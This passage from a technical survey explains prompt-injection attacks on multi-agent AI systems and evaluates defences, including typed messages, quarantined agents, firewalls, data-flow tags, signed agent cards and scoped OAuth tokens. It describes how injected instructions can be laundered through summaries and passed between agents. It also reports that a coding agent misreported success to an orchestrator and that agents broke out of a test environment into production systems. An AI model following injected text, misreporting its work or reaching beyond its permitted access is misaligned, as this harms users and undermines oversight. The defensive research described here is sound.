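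This suggests putting a resistant model where outside text first enters the system. But a summary can also give an instruction more authority. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) studied nine open-source coding agents that summarise their conversation when the context window fills up, then continue from the summary. Five first convert the conversation into plain text, with labels showing who wrote each part. An attacker can put a fake user label in a file or web page. In 87% to 100% of tests on these five agents, the summary recorded the attacker's text as the user's instruction. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field, and the attack never worked on them.

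The software had removed the information about who wrote the text before the summarising model saw it, so the model made no obvious mistake. A prompt that warned the summariser about injections stopped only 13% to 25% of the attacks. In tests with a full context window, the agents went on to run the attacker's command about 20% to 40% of the time.

Whether an injected instruction spreads also depends on what the next agent accepts. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool that could only check whether a computer was reachable at a given address. The attack through another agent then failed on all three models they tested, because the receiving agent copied only the address and dropped the malicious command attached to it. However, the tool did not stop attacks from the user or from a document. When they used a file-search program that can also run other commands, the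 attack through another agent worked again on all three models.

A refusal stops the attack only if it reaches the component that controls the action. In one of Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI tests, the coding agent recognised the malicious code and wrote warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. In an AutoGen test, the coding agent refused to write the code. The file-reading agent wrote it instead, adding a comment not to execute it, and another agent executed it.

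An agent can also refuse to act on an instruction and still spread it. In the OpenClaw tests, Kimi K2.5 ran the attacker's command in 48% of trials but passed the instructions on in 55%. An instruction that one agent refuses can also remain where another agent will read it later. Li and colleagues at Perplexity warn that instructions can persist in the memory or workspace that agents share, which makes recovery harder.

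In a small test from October, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a group chat revealed a secret, but the other two did not repeat it. In a system that used A2A, a prompt asking for sensitive information failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times per trial worked in three of five. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an initial refusal may not last.

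### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defences at several points in a chain. Their system analysed financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialists, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 injected texts each. At first, the only protection was a set of rules in the agents' system prompts. They then added four defences:

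- signed messages with a record of which agents had contributed
- checks on everything entering or leaving an agent, using a schema, an injection classifier and a length limit
- access only to the tools that each agent's role required
- a monitor that looked for unusual patterns of communication

| Where the attack enters | Routes | Prompt rules only | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
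| Tool results and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that overall injection success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the last column of their own breakdown averages about 3.2% across the 14 routes. Either would be a large improvement, but several features of the study make its results hard to apply elsewhere.

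The researchers ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest of the three rates. The 31.2% therefore combines the worst results from different models and may be higher than the rate for any single model. With 50 texts per route, the individual rates are also imprecise. The highest, 48% for instructions in retrieved documents, has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

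The attacks were also better adapted to the original system than to the defended one, because Paul and Nandy revised texts that failed against the prompt rules but kept the set fixed when they added the defences. An attacker who could test new texts against all four defences would probably do better. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this, and expect their defences to make adaptation harder but not to prevent it.

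Signing alone reduced the success rate of attacks in messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, which the paper attributes to injected text being unable to forge a signature. This result is difficult to explain, because signing would stop an outsider from inserting a message, but if the research agent in the travel example copied an instruction into its notes, it would sign those notes with its own valid key. Restricting tools has a clearer effect, although a misled agent can still send false information to another agent with more access.

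The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run. Paul and Nandy do not report how many legitimate tasks the system still completed, but their classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. A typical run had 15 messages between agents, so if the false alarms were independent, about 30% of harmless runs would have at least one.

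## Restricting what may cross the interface

Instructions in a fare note can affect the travel assistant only if its model reads the note. Some defences therefore limit what outside text can reach or change, in case the model is deceived. They rely less on training the model to resist attacks or on a classifier to detect them, so more persuasive wording helps an attacker much less.

### Typed messages

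A typed message contains only values such as numbers, dates or items from a fixed list, with little or no free text. The airline's reply to a flight search could have just three fields:

```
{
  "status": "AVAILABLE",
  "date": "2026-12-11",
  "extra_cost": 55.00
}
```

The assistant's own software has to enforce the limits, since a malicious service would ignore them. Suppose it accepts four status codes, any date in the next year, and extra costs from £0.00 to £60.00. The number of possible replies is:

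```
4 × 365 × 6,001 = 8,761,460
```

That is about 23 bits of information, slightly less than three characters of ordinary text. An attacker who controls the reply completely can choose any of these messages, but none of them can contain a request for the passenger's passport details.

The attacker can still lie. A malicious airline can quote £55 and charge £155, or return a "sold out" status code for Friday so that the passenger buys a more expensive ticket for Saturday. A spending limit on the passenger's card would stop the overcharge. To catch the false status code, the assistant would need another source, such as a second seller.

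The typed reply also omits the partner's note, which is usually useful. The developer can add a field for the baggage allowance in kilograms, but only if they think of it in advance. Alternatively, the software can show the note to the passenger without passing it to the model. The model then can't use the note to compare flights, and the note may still deceive the passenger.

### Type-directed privilege separation

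Many services will keep replying in free text, so the caller may have to produce the typed values itself. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents for this. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent chooses the actions.

1. The developer defines a handoff, which is the set of fields that the quarantined agent may return. Each value must be a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or an item from a fixed list.
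2. The quarantined agent reads the text and fills in the fields. An injection may take it over completely at this point.
3. Ordinary software enforces the handoff's schema.
4. The privileged agent decides what to do from the user's request and the handoff. It never sees the original text.

Lists in a handoff have to be short, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message. The quarantined agent can also store text in an opaque variable. The privileged agent can't read this text, but software can copy it into an email or a calendar entry.

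Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a protected agent for each of three tasks:

| Task and model | What the handoff contains | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting, GPT-4o | Time slots the other person suggested | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Type of bug, size of fix, files and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

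The attacks were fixed texts, but the zero success rates should also hold against better attacks, because no wording can turn a score or a line number into an instruction. An attacker can still make the quarantined agent return a false score. The shopping agent limits the damage by using the median score, which one manipulated review can't move far if there are many others.

The protected bug fixer completed about a third fewer tasks, even though Jacob and colleagues found a way to use more of the bug report. A planning agent wrote three repair plans from the handoff alone, and a model that had read the report picked the best one and returned only its number. This method still couldn't convey everything in the report, and they attribute the loss to how much real bug reports depend on explanations in ordinary language.

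They do not count misinformation as prompt injection, so their guarantee doesn't cover a bug report that sends the agent to the wrong file. Opaque text can also cause trouble later. In the scheduling task, the meeting's description goes into the calendar unread, and another agent may read it there.

### Firewalls between agents

A conversation between two companies' agents has many messages, and each one can try to manipulate the recipient or extract information. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put two filters around the user's assistant. The Language Converter Firewall handles incoming messages:

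1. A language model converts the other agent's message into named fields from a schema for the task, such as a room type or a price per night.
2. Ordinary software removes any field that is not in the schema and any value of the wrong type.
3. The software replaces names with identifiers. If an attacker names a hotel after an instruction, the assistant sees only `hotel_3`.
4. The assistant reads the result and writes its answer. The software then restores the real names before sending it.

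The guarantee holds even if the message deceives the model in step 1, because the software in steps 2 and 3 controls what gets through.

The Data Abstraction Firewall limits how much detail about the user reaches the assistant. For example, it replaces a home address with "the Paris area" or an exact age with "adult". It never reads the other agent's messages, so they can't influence it. A language model wrote the rules for both firewalls from example conversations.

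Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. Security attacks try to change the assistant's choices or misuse its tools, while privacy attacks try to extract personal information. These are the travel results without and with both firewalls:

| Model | Security attacks that succeeded | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Required sub-goals covered during security attacks |
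|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% → 3.3% | 88.5% → 7.8% | 95.4% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% → 2.3% | 67.2% → 9.2% | 90.3% → 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% → 1.2% | 27.6% → 8.1% | 78.9% → 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% → 1.1% | 55.8% → 7.3% | 94.3% → 98.1% |

The converter accounts for most of the security improvement. On its own, it reduced GPT-5's rate to 1.1%, within the margin of error of the result with both firewalls. Protecting privacy required both firewalls, as GPT-5's rate was 20.7% with only the converter and 29.3% with only the abstraction filter. Most of the remaining privacy failures involved too much detail, such as naming the user's sports when "high-risk activities" would have been enough.

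About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were attempts to steer the user's choices, mostly by selling unneeded insurance. An unnecessary add-on is still a valid product with a valid price, so the converter lets it through. Abdelnabi and colleagues also point out that false figures may become more convincing once the converter strips away the sales talk, because pushy language can arouse suspicion. They suggest checking prices against a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

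The airline could put a similar converter in front of its own agent. If the schema had no field for an email address, the request to send the itinerary to lisbon-trip@mail.example would never reach the agent. The converter would block the request whether or not the address came from a stranger, so a passenger who wanted the itinerary sent there would have to arrange it another way.

The method suits travel because most of what the agents need to exchange fits a list of fields. The generated schemas had between 112 and 217 fields. In open-ended work, such as writing code together, more of the content would have to be free text, and replacing it with identifiers would make it useless to the assistant. Each firewall also adds one model call per turn.

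### Isolated applications and plans fixed in advance

IsolateGPT is designed to stop one malicious application from affecting the others. Each application runs in its own environment, called a spoke, and communicates only through a central hub. A planner in the hub reads the user's request and the applications' descriptions, then lists the applications that might help. Another model in the hub, the execution manager, calls them one at a time and reads each result before deciding what to do next.

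This design assumes that descriptions and results are safe for the hub's models to read. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, demonstrated three attacks that exploit this. The user asks for the fare between two streets from two ride services, the honest MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide:

- QuickRide's description tells the planner to leave out MetroHail, so the user sees only QuickRide's fare.
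- QuickRide's result claims that fare applications are compromised, and the execution manager stops before calling MetroHail.
- QuickRide's result tells the execution manager to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the user sees the false figure.

The researchers give no success rates for these attacks, but they worked on IsolateGPT's public software. Their own system, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), settles the plan before any model reads an application's output:

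1. An abstract planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program calls imaginary applications, such as a fare calculator, because the planner doesn't know which ones the user has installed.
2. A concrete planner looks for an installed application to fill each role. It judges each candidate separately, so QuickRide's description can't count against MetroHail.
3. Ordinary software checks the program against rules about where data may go. For example, it can reject a plan that would pass bank details to an email application.
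4. The program runs, with each application in its own container. It treats results as typed data, and no model reads them to choose the next step.

When QuickRide returned a sentence where ACE expected a number, ACE reported a type error and still showed MetroHail's real fare. QuickRide could still have returned a false number without causing a type error.

On InjecAgent, none of the 1,054 injections made ACE run the attacker's application. ACE ran the right application in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5 72B. This measure ignores whether the answer was correct. On three sets of tasks that check the final result, ACE with GPT-4o scored 100%, 80% and 81%. Finding the right applications can be expensive. Each query cost about $0.01 with one tool and $0.55 with 26.

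ACE assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the user has labelled sensitive data correctly. *ACE*, an earlier version of the paper (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), notes that the check will miss leaks from sources the user failed to label. The plan can contain conditions and loops, so it could choose the cheapest morning flight, but it could not adapt if the airline replied with a question that the plan did not cover.

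### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan doesn't stop untrusted text from changing the values that the plan uses. Suppose the passenger asks the assistant to move the flight and tell the conference organisers the new arrival time. The assistant might write this program:

```
page    = read_page("conference website")
address = quarantined_model("find the contact address", page)
flight  = change_booking("QX7T4M", "2026-12-11")
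send_email(address, flight)
```

A stranger who has edited the page can't add a line to the program, but can change the address.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, addresses both risks. A model writes the program from the user's request, a quarantined model processes outside text, and a special interpreter runs the program. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these tags against a policy before every tool call. In this example, the policy could block sending flight details to an address taken from a public web page. Such a policy would also block the organisers' real address, so the passenger might have to confirm that address first.

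The guarantee depends on a trustworthy request, a correct policy and an interpreter that tracks every value. The tags also have to cover indirect effects. If the program chooses between two messages based on the page's content, the page influences what is sent even if neither message contains its text. CaMeL tracks this influence only in its strict mode, which also tags values with the conditions that led to them.

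FIDES also labels data, but its planner can choose actions as it goes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes how FIDES labels messages and tool results by trust and confidentiality, and allows a call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. If the whole context shares one trust label, a single untrusted fare note blocks every later call that requires trusted input, so FIDES needs a way to use outside information without adding the text to the planner's context. Its developers suggest returning true-or-false values and items from a fixed list, which is close to the method Jacob and colleagues tested.

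### Keeping raw results out of the main agent's context

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo to measure whether injections succeed more often when they enter the context earlier. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, injections that entered in the first tool result succeeded 60.5% of the time. The rate was 15.4% for the second result, 5.9% for the third and zero for the fourth.

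Their system, AgentSys, handles each tool call in a separate context:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and states which fields it wants back, before seeing any output.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the raw output and extracts those fields. It does not see the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. If the worker wants to call another tool that could change something, such as sending an email, a validator first compares the call with the user's request. The validator is a language model that never sees raw tool output.
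4. If the validator refuses, another model removes text that looks like instructions from the output, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.
5. The main agent accepts the worker's answer if it is a valid JSON object, and discards the rest of the worker's context.

This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed plan, but the guarantee is weaker. The fields can contain free text, so an attacker's sentence may still reach the main agent. The final check covers only the JSON format, and the validator could make a mistake.

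Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini and the benchmark's standard attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

IsolateGPT's zero means little, since it completed so few tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute the low utility of both IsolateGPT and CaMeL to rigid execution paths. The choice of model may also matter. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing the data, so it would probably complete more tasks with a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini.

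Separate contexts provided much of the protection in AgentSys. With separate contexts but no validator or cleaning step, the attack success rate was 2.2%, although the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks (56.1%). With the validator and cleaning step but a single shared context, the attack success rate was 8.6%. Cleaning every tool result, instead of only after a refusal, reduced the rate to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 50.9% of ordinary tasks because cleaning removed information it needed.

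### Trade-offs between design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents that read untrusted text, and most of the systems above use at least one. By design, each pattern prevents the agent from handling arbitrary tasks.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which action it picks, if the text is in the request |
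| Plan-then-execute | Fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Reads each document in isolation and combines restricted results | The result for that document |
| Dual LLM | Handles outside text through variables it can't read | The contents of those variables |
| Code-then-execute | Writes a program, then runs it on outside data | The data that the program processes |
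| Context-minimisation | Removes the request from the context after turning it into a query | The query |

An action-selector at the airline could send the passenger a link to the booking page, but it couldn't compare Friday's flights and recommend one. A plan-then-execute agent could run a search and then email the results. A malicious fare note could change what that email says, but not who receives it if the plan has already set the recipient.

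Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute both treat the request as trustworthy, so they are a better fit for the travel assistant, which works for the passenger, than for the airline's agent, which receives requests from anyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns for a customer-service chatbot, and suggest the dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern for a booking assistant.

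### A formal test for stopping injection

Benchmarks show only that particular attacks failed. Proving that a defence stops prompt injection requires a definition of success. One classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. Many useful agents fail this test. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times has to reveal something about the calendar.

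Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call, controls both agents. In simplified form, the definition is:

```
Two runs leak the pair of secrets (s1, s2) if:
  - one run contains s1 and the other contains s2
  - the attacker supplies the same text in both runs
  - the attacker sees something different in each run

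An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can
leak every pair of secrets that the agent leaks, starting
from the same memory and trusted inputs.
```

Suppose the assistant's plan is to fetch Friday's flights and show them to the passenger, but a fare note contains an instruction to email the passport number to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the stranger receives different emails in two runs that differ only in that number, so the assistant leaks the pair. The reference agent sends no email in either run, whatever the note contains, so the assistant is not relatively secure.

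The assistant that answers meeting requests can pass this test. A prompt injection may make it send the calendar, but the attacker could have got the same calendar with an ordinary request.

The definition has a gap, because the attacker may need to send the reference agent a different message for each pair of secrets. Suppose the airline's agent lets callers guess a booking's four-digit PIN and answers yes or no. An injection that reveals the whole PIN still counts as relatively secure, since for any two PINs some guess would distinguish them, even though finding the PIN by guessing could take thousands of attempts instead of one. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rules out this case.

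Neither version measures utility. A monitor that denies every call passes both.

Dongol's main theorem is about a fence, a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection can call and never gives one back, the agent is relatively secure for every plan and every wording of the attack. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proof, which relies on several assumptions:

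- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
- The model's decision about when to obey does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any denied calls.

In the flight example, the assistant would lose its email tool before the fare note reached the model. It could still show the flights, but it couldn't email them to a colleague, even if the passenger had asked it to.

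The theorem covers only part of the travel example. It does not apply to a malicious airline that writes each reply after seeing the assistant's query, to chains of agents, or to agents that choose every call as they go. It also covers only leaks, so an injection that cancels the passenger's flight without revealing anything does not count as a failure.

### Verdicts on specific defences

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents. Some verdicts cover every attack of a certain kind, while others cover only the attack in the example. These are the most relevant ones:

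| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Block sending before the first untrusted read | Secure |
| Block sending after that read | Leaks |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before the read | Secure against injected messages |
| Allow one message, still unused at the read | Leaks |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Leaks |
| User approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see timing |
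| Spotlighting | Leaks, unless the model respects the marking |
| Dual LLM without tags | Leaks |
| Dual LLM with CaMeL-style tags | Secure, but also blocks the honest reply; leaks if the attacker sees refused requests |
| The same tags, when the plan branches on an untrusted answer | Leaks |

Approving only the tool doesn't prevent the attack, because an injected call can use the approval first. The passenger approves an email to the hotel, but the model first follows the instruction in the fare note and tries to send an email containing the passport number. The monitor allows that email, then blocks the one to the hotel because the approval has been used. If the passenger approves the exact text and recipient instead, the injected email doesn't match and the monitor denies it.

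The last verdict in the table also matters for typed messages. In that example, a quarantined model reads both the attacker's text and the user's private notes, and the plan then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them from the digit. A true-or-false value can't contain an instruction, but it can still reveal private information if the quarantined model has access to it.

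An agent can also regain withdrawn tools too early. In another example, an agent works in a loop and gets its email tool back at the start of each round, while a malicious email from the previous round is still in its context. The model follows the instructions in that email and leaks the new round's data. Dongol recommends restoring tools only in a fresh session, after clearing everything the model has kept from untrusted text.

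Developers can't rely on checking each tool separately. One of the example agents is secure if it can only read an inbox or only fetch web pages. With both tools, it can read an attacker's email and then send the user's account number to the attacker inside a web address.

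## Identity, delegated permissions and message records

The designs in the previous section mostly assume that the user's request is trustworthy. The airline can't assume this, because its agent receives requests from other companies' agents, and the text of a message doesn't show whether the passenger wanted what it asks for. The airline needs evidence from outside the text to answer three questions:

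1. Who sent this message?
2. Whom does the sender act for?
3. Is this action allowed?

Each question needs its own check. The travel assistant's company can prove that it sent a message even if no passenger asked for it. A passenger may have connected the assistant to their airline account without agreeing to this change.

### Signing agent cards and messages

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The airline creates signatures with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. The A2A Project's specification applies this to agent cards as follows:

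1. The airline takes its agent card without the `signatures` field and puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Without this step, two programs could write the same card differently and the check would fail.
2. The airline signs that text and adds the signature to the card, along with an ID for the key.
3. The travel assistant's software fetches the card, removes the signature and rebuilds the standard form.
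4. It finds the public key with that ID and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the airline's address or a skill description since the airline signed the card.

Encryption protects a card only while it travels over a connection. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that a signature stays with the card, so it still works after a registry or cache has stored a copy.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the card belongs to the airline. The signature can include a web address for the public key, so an attacker could copy the airline's card, change the address for bookings, sign the result with their own key and link to that key. That signature would also be valid, so the assistant's developer has to decide in advance which keys or organisations to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that this policy should cover revoked keys and cards. Signing is optional in A2A,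 although clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

A2A messages have no signature field, but developers can sign them in a similar way. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft standard for giving agents access to resources, builds on an existing method for signing web requests. A message signature should also cover the recipient, the time and a unique number. Otherwise, an attacker who obtained a signed request could send it again.

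Signing stops an outsider from inserting a message between two agents, but an agent also signs any text it has copied into its own messages. If the travel assistant's request includes a stranger's email address from a conference page, the signature proves that the assistant sent the address but not that the passenger chose it. The same problem arises when the airline's reply contains a partner's fare note. The signature still shows which company to contact if the message causes harm.

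### A token for one flight change

To establish whom the assistant acts for and what it may do, the airline can use an access token, a piece of data that a program presents with a request to show what it may do. Most such systems use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. For the flight change, it could work like this:

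1. The assistant's software asks the airline's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, for permission to change booking QX7T4M once for at most £60.
2. The passenger logs in on the airline's own page, sees those limits and approves them.
3. The authorisation server issues a token that only the airline's agent may accept.
4. The assistant sends its plain-language request, with the token in a header that neither company's model reads.
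5. The airline agent's model emits a `change_booking` call. Ordinary software exchanges the assistant's token for a second one, which the booking API accepts, and attaches it to the call.

The second token might contain:

```
{
  "issuer": "https://login.airline.example",
  "audience": "https://bookings.airline.example",
  "on_behalf_of": "passenger-20817",
  "agents": ["travel-assistant", "airline-agent"],
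  "token_id": "c81f-44d2",
  "expires": "2026-12-08T14:10:00Z",
  "permits": {
    "operation": "change_booking",
    "booking": "QX7T4M",
    "max_extra": 60.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "uses": 1
  }
}
```

Before making the change, the API runs these checks:

```
refuse unless:
  the airline's authorisation server signed the token
  the audience is this API
  the token has not expired
  no earlier change has used this token_id
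  the call is change_booking for QX7T4M
  the extra cost, from the airline's own prices, is at most £60
```

In the earlier version of this example, the model copied the £60 limit from the request into the API call, so injected text could have led it to write £600. The limit in the token comes from the passenger's approval, and the model can't change it. The API also looks up the price itself instead of relying on a figure from the model. If a reply gets lost and the agent repeats the call, the API can recognise the token's ID and return the original result without charging twice.

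The token also determines whether the API will send the itinerary to lisbon-trip@mail.example. It doesn't permit sending anything to a new address, so the API refuses the request regardless of who wrote that part of the message.

The model could still make other mistakes, such as picking the 12:20 flight or a Saturday flight within the price limit. The airline could add a date and a latest departure time to the token, but then the passenger would have more to read before approving it, and the token would fail more often when plans change slightly.

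If the airline's agent instead used one powerful account for every caller, it would be a confused deputy, and only the model and the agent's own software could prevent a wrong change. The API's log would also be less useful, because every change would appear under the same account.

Narrow permissions can also limit damage when nobody is attacking. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark broke out of their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help them solve it. AGNTCY blames permissions granted to an agent as a whole instead of for a specific task.

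But tokens like the one above are still mostly a design. AGNTCY gives an example token that lists the user, the chain of agents, the task's ID and the permitted action, but says its identity service doesn't issue such tokens yet. The service currently lets administrators allow or deny each tool by name. Such a rule could let an agent call `change_booking`, but wouldn't limit the agent to one booking or one passenger's request.

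### Narrowing permissions at each handover

When an agent delegates part of a task, the next agent should receive only the permissions it needs for that part. In the chain that starts with the company's research agent, the permissions could be:

| Agent | Permission | Maximum extra cost | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | None | None | Not applicable |
| Planning agent | Search flights and change either of the passenger's two bookings | £150 | One day |
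| Travel assistant | Search flights and change QX7T4M once | £60 | One hour |
| Airline's agent | Change QX7T4M once | £60 | Ten minutes |

The authorisation server enforces the narrowing whenever it issues a new token:

```
new permissions = permissions requested ∩ permissions already held
```

The symbol ∩ means that the new token includes only what appears in both sets. If the airline's agent asks for a limit of £80, it still gets £60. The research agent reads pages that strangers can edit, so it has no permission to change bookings.

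In the ServiceNow case, a ticket-reading agent passed a task to a second agent that ran with all of the administrator's permissions. If the second agent had received only the first agent's permission to read the ticket it was handling, it could not have opened or copied the confidential ticket.

Agents shouldn't forward the token they received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token to another API, and requires it to obtain a separate one. Otherwise, the second API may accept a token that wasn't issued for it, or assume that the MCP server has already checked the token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the second API's log may also show the wrong program as the source of the request.

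Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. If an attacker steals one, a short lifetime limits how long they can use it. AGNTCY's example also ties the token to a key, so a thief would need the agent's private key as well.

Permissions can be narrowed only so far, because the last agent in the chain still needs enough of them to do the job. An injected instruction that stays within those permissions will pass every check.

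### Records of where text came from

A provenance record shows where a piece of text or data came from and who has handled it. For the email address in the travel assistant's request, it might look like this:

```
{
  "value": "lisbon-trip@mail.example",
  "source": "public web page (conference site)",
  "read_by": "research-agent",
  "passed_on_by": ["planning-agent", "travel-assistant"],
  "confirmed_by_passenger": false
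}
```

The airline's software could refuse to send personal data to any address taken from a public page unless the passenger has confirmed the address. This rule relies on where the address came from, which the airline can't determine from the message alone. Unlike an injection classifier, the rule doesn't require judging whether the sentence looks suspicious.

The record is only as reliable as the software that creates it. If the research agent's model writes the `source` field, an injection can make it list the passenger as the source of the address. Ordinary software should attach the label when it fetches the page, and keep it attached as agents copy the value. This is hardest when a model rewrites several sources into one paragraph. The cautious solution is to give the paragraph the label of its least trusted source, but then the airline will refuse more legitimate requests. The airline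 also has to decide whether to trust records from another company. A signature would show that a record hasn't changed since the company signed it, but not that the record was true.

Records also help people investigate after something goes wrong. To find out why an itinerary went to a stranger, an investigator would need to connect the web page, the research agent's notes, the assistant's request and the airline's API call. A shared ID on each makes this possible. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents a standard way to include such IDs in MCP requests, and A2A tasks have their own IDs. But Ghumare notes that developers complain about gaps, because a request can pass through A2A, a gateway and several MCP servers, each with separate monitoring.

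A2A's specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but restricts the personal data and credentials that logs may contain. A full copy of every message would therefore be a poor audit log, though it would help an investigator. *A2A Trust*, an IETF draft from September 2026, proposes a standard format for log entries and for permissions that cross company boundaries.

### How MCP's authorisation rules have changed

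MCP's rules are based on OAuth and have become stricter over three revisions:

| Revision | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Clients must request each token for one named server | One service reusing a token at another |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for more permissions when a call needs them | Clients asking for everything at the start |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server a response names | A malicious authorisation server obtaining another server's codes |
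| July 2026 | Clients must not reuse their credentials with a different authorisation server | Credentials reaching the wrong server |
| July 2026 | MCP deprecated automatic registration by clients | Client identities that aren't tied to a web address |

*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that the June 2025 rules had already removed much of the need for companies to write their own protections against confused deputies. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the November change, which lets users grant permissions gradually.

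The check on the authorisation server's name matters because an assistant may use dozens of services, each with its own authorisation server. After a user approves access, the authorisation server sends the client a short code to exchange for a token. An attacker who runs one of these servers can try to get the client to send them a code that a legitimate server issued. The client now compares the server name in the response with the one it expected, and stops if they differ. Authorisation servers don't have to include their name yet, but a later revision should require it.

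The last change in the table concerns clients and servers with no previous relationship. Automatic registration still works, but a future version of MCP will remove it. MCP recommends instead that the travel assistant give a web address as its identity. The airline's authorisation server then fetches a document containing the assistant's details from that address. Fetching an address supplied by a stranger creates a risk of server-side request forgery, so authorisation servers also need protections against that.

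Authorisation is still optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for servers reached over the web, while programs running on the user's computer should get their credentials from their environment. Permissions are called scopes and have names such as `files:write`. The specification doesn't define a scope for one booking with a £60 limit, so the airline would have to create one.

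Under one rule, when a call needs an additional scope, the client should request it along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. Over a long session, an assistant could therefore collect far more permissions than its current task requires. Developers can avoid this by starting each task with a new token.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July revision as a decisive effort to fix earlier failures, including confused deputies. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a post by the security vendor Tigera, agrees that the changes fix real problems but says the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation, audit or authorisation of individual requests. The two assessments are compatible because the new rules mostly help a client send the right credential to the right server. They don't establish whether the passenger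 wanted this flight change.

### The criticism that MCP now leaves enforcement to developers

Kale argues that the July revision shifts enforcement to developers, mainly because of the handle, the string that now identifies a half-finished booking between calls. An injection in a support ticket or a tool result could make an agent reveal a handle, which Kale says an attacker could then use as a valid credential.

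That would work only on a server that breaks the rules. MCP's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle together with the user's ID, which the server takes from the verified token:

```
stored under:  passenger-20817 : handle-7f3a
```

If an attacker sends the same handle while logged in as someone else, the server finds nothing. Stolen session IDs were also a threat under the old design, so sessions did not provide complete protection.

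But Kale is right about who now has to do the work. The old session ID travelled in a header outside the message, while a handle is an ordinary argument that the model reads and copies, so injected text has more opportunity to expose or replace the handle. Tying handles to users doesn't help if the injection swaps one of the passenger's half-finished bookings for another, because both belong to the passenger.

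Some developers probably won't follow the guidance. Kale cites an April scan that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet. The figure indicates how many separate operators have to get these checks right, though not how many of the services required a login.

### What A2A 1.0 requires

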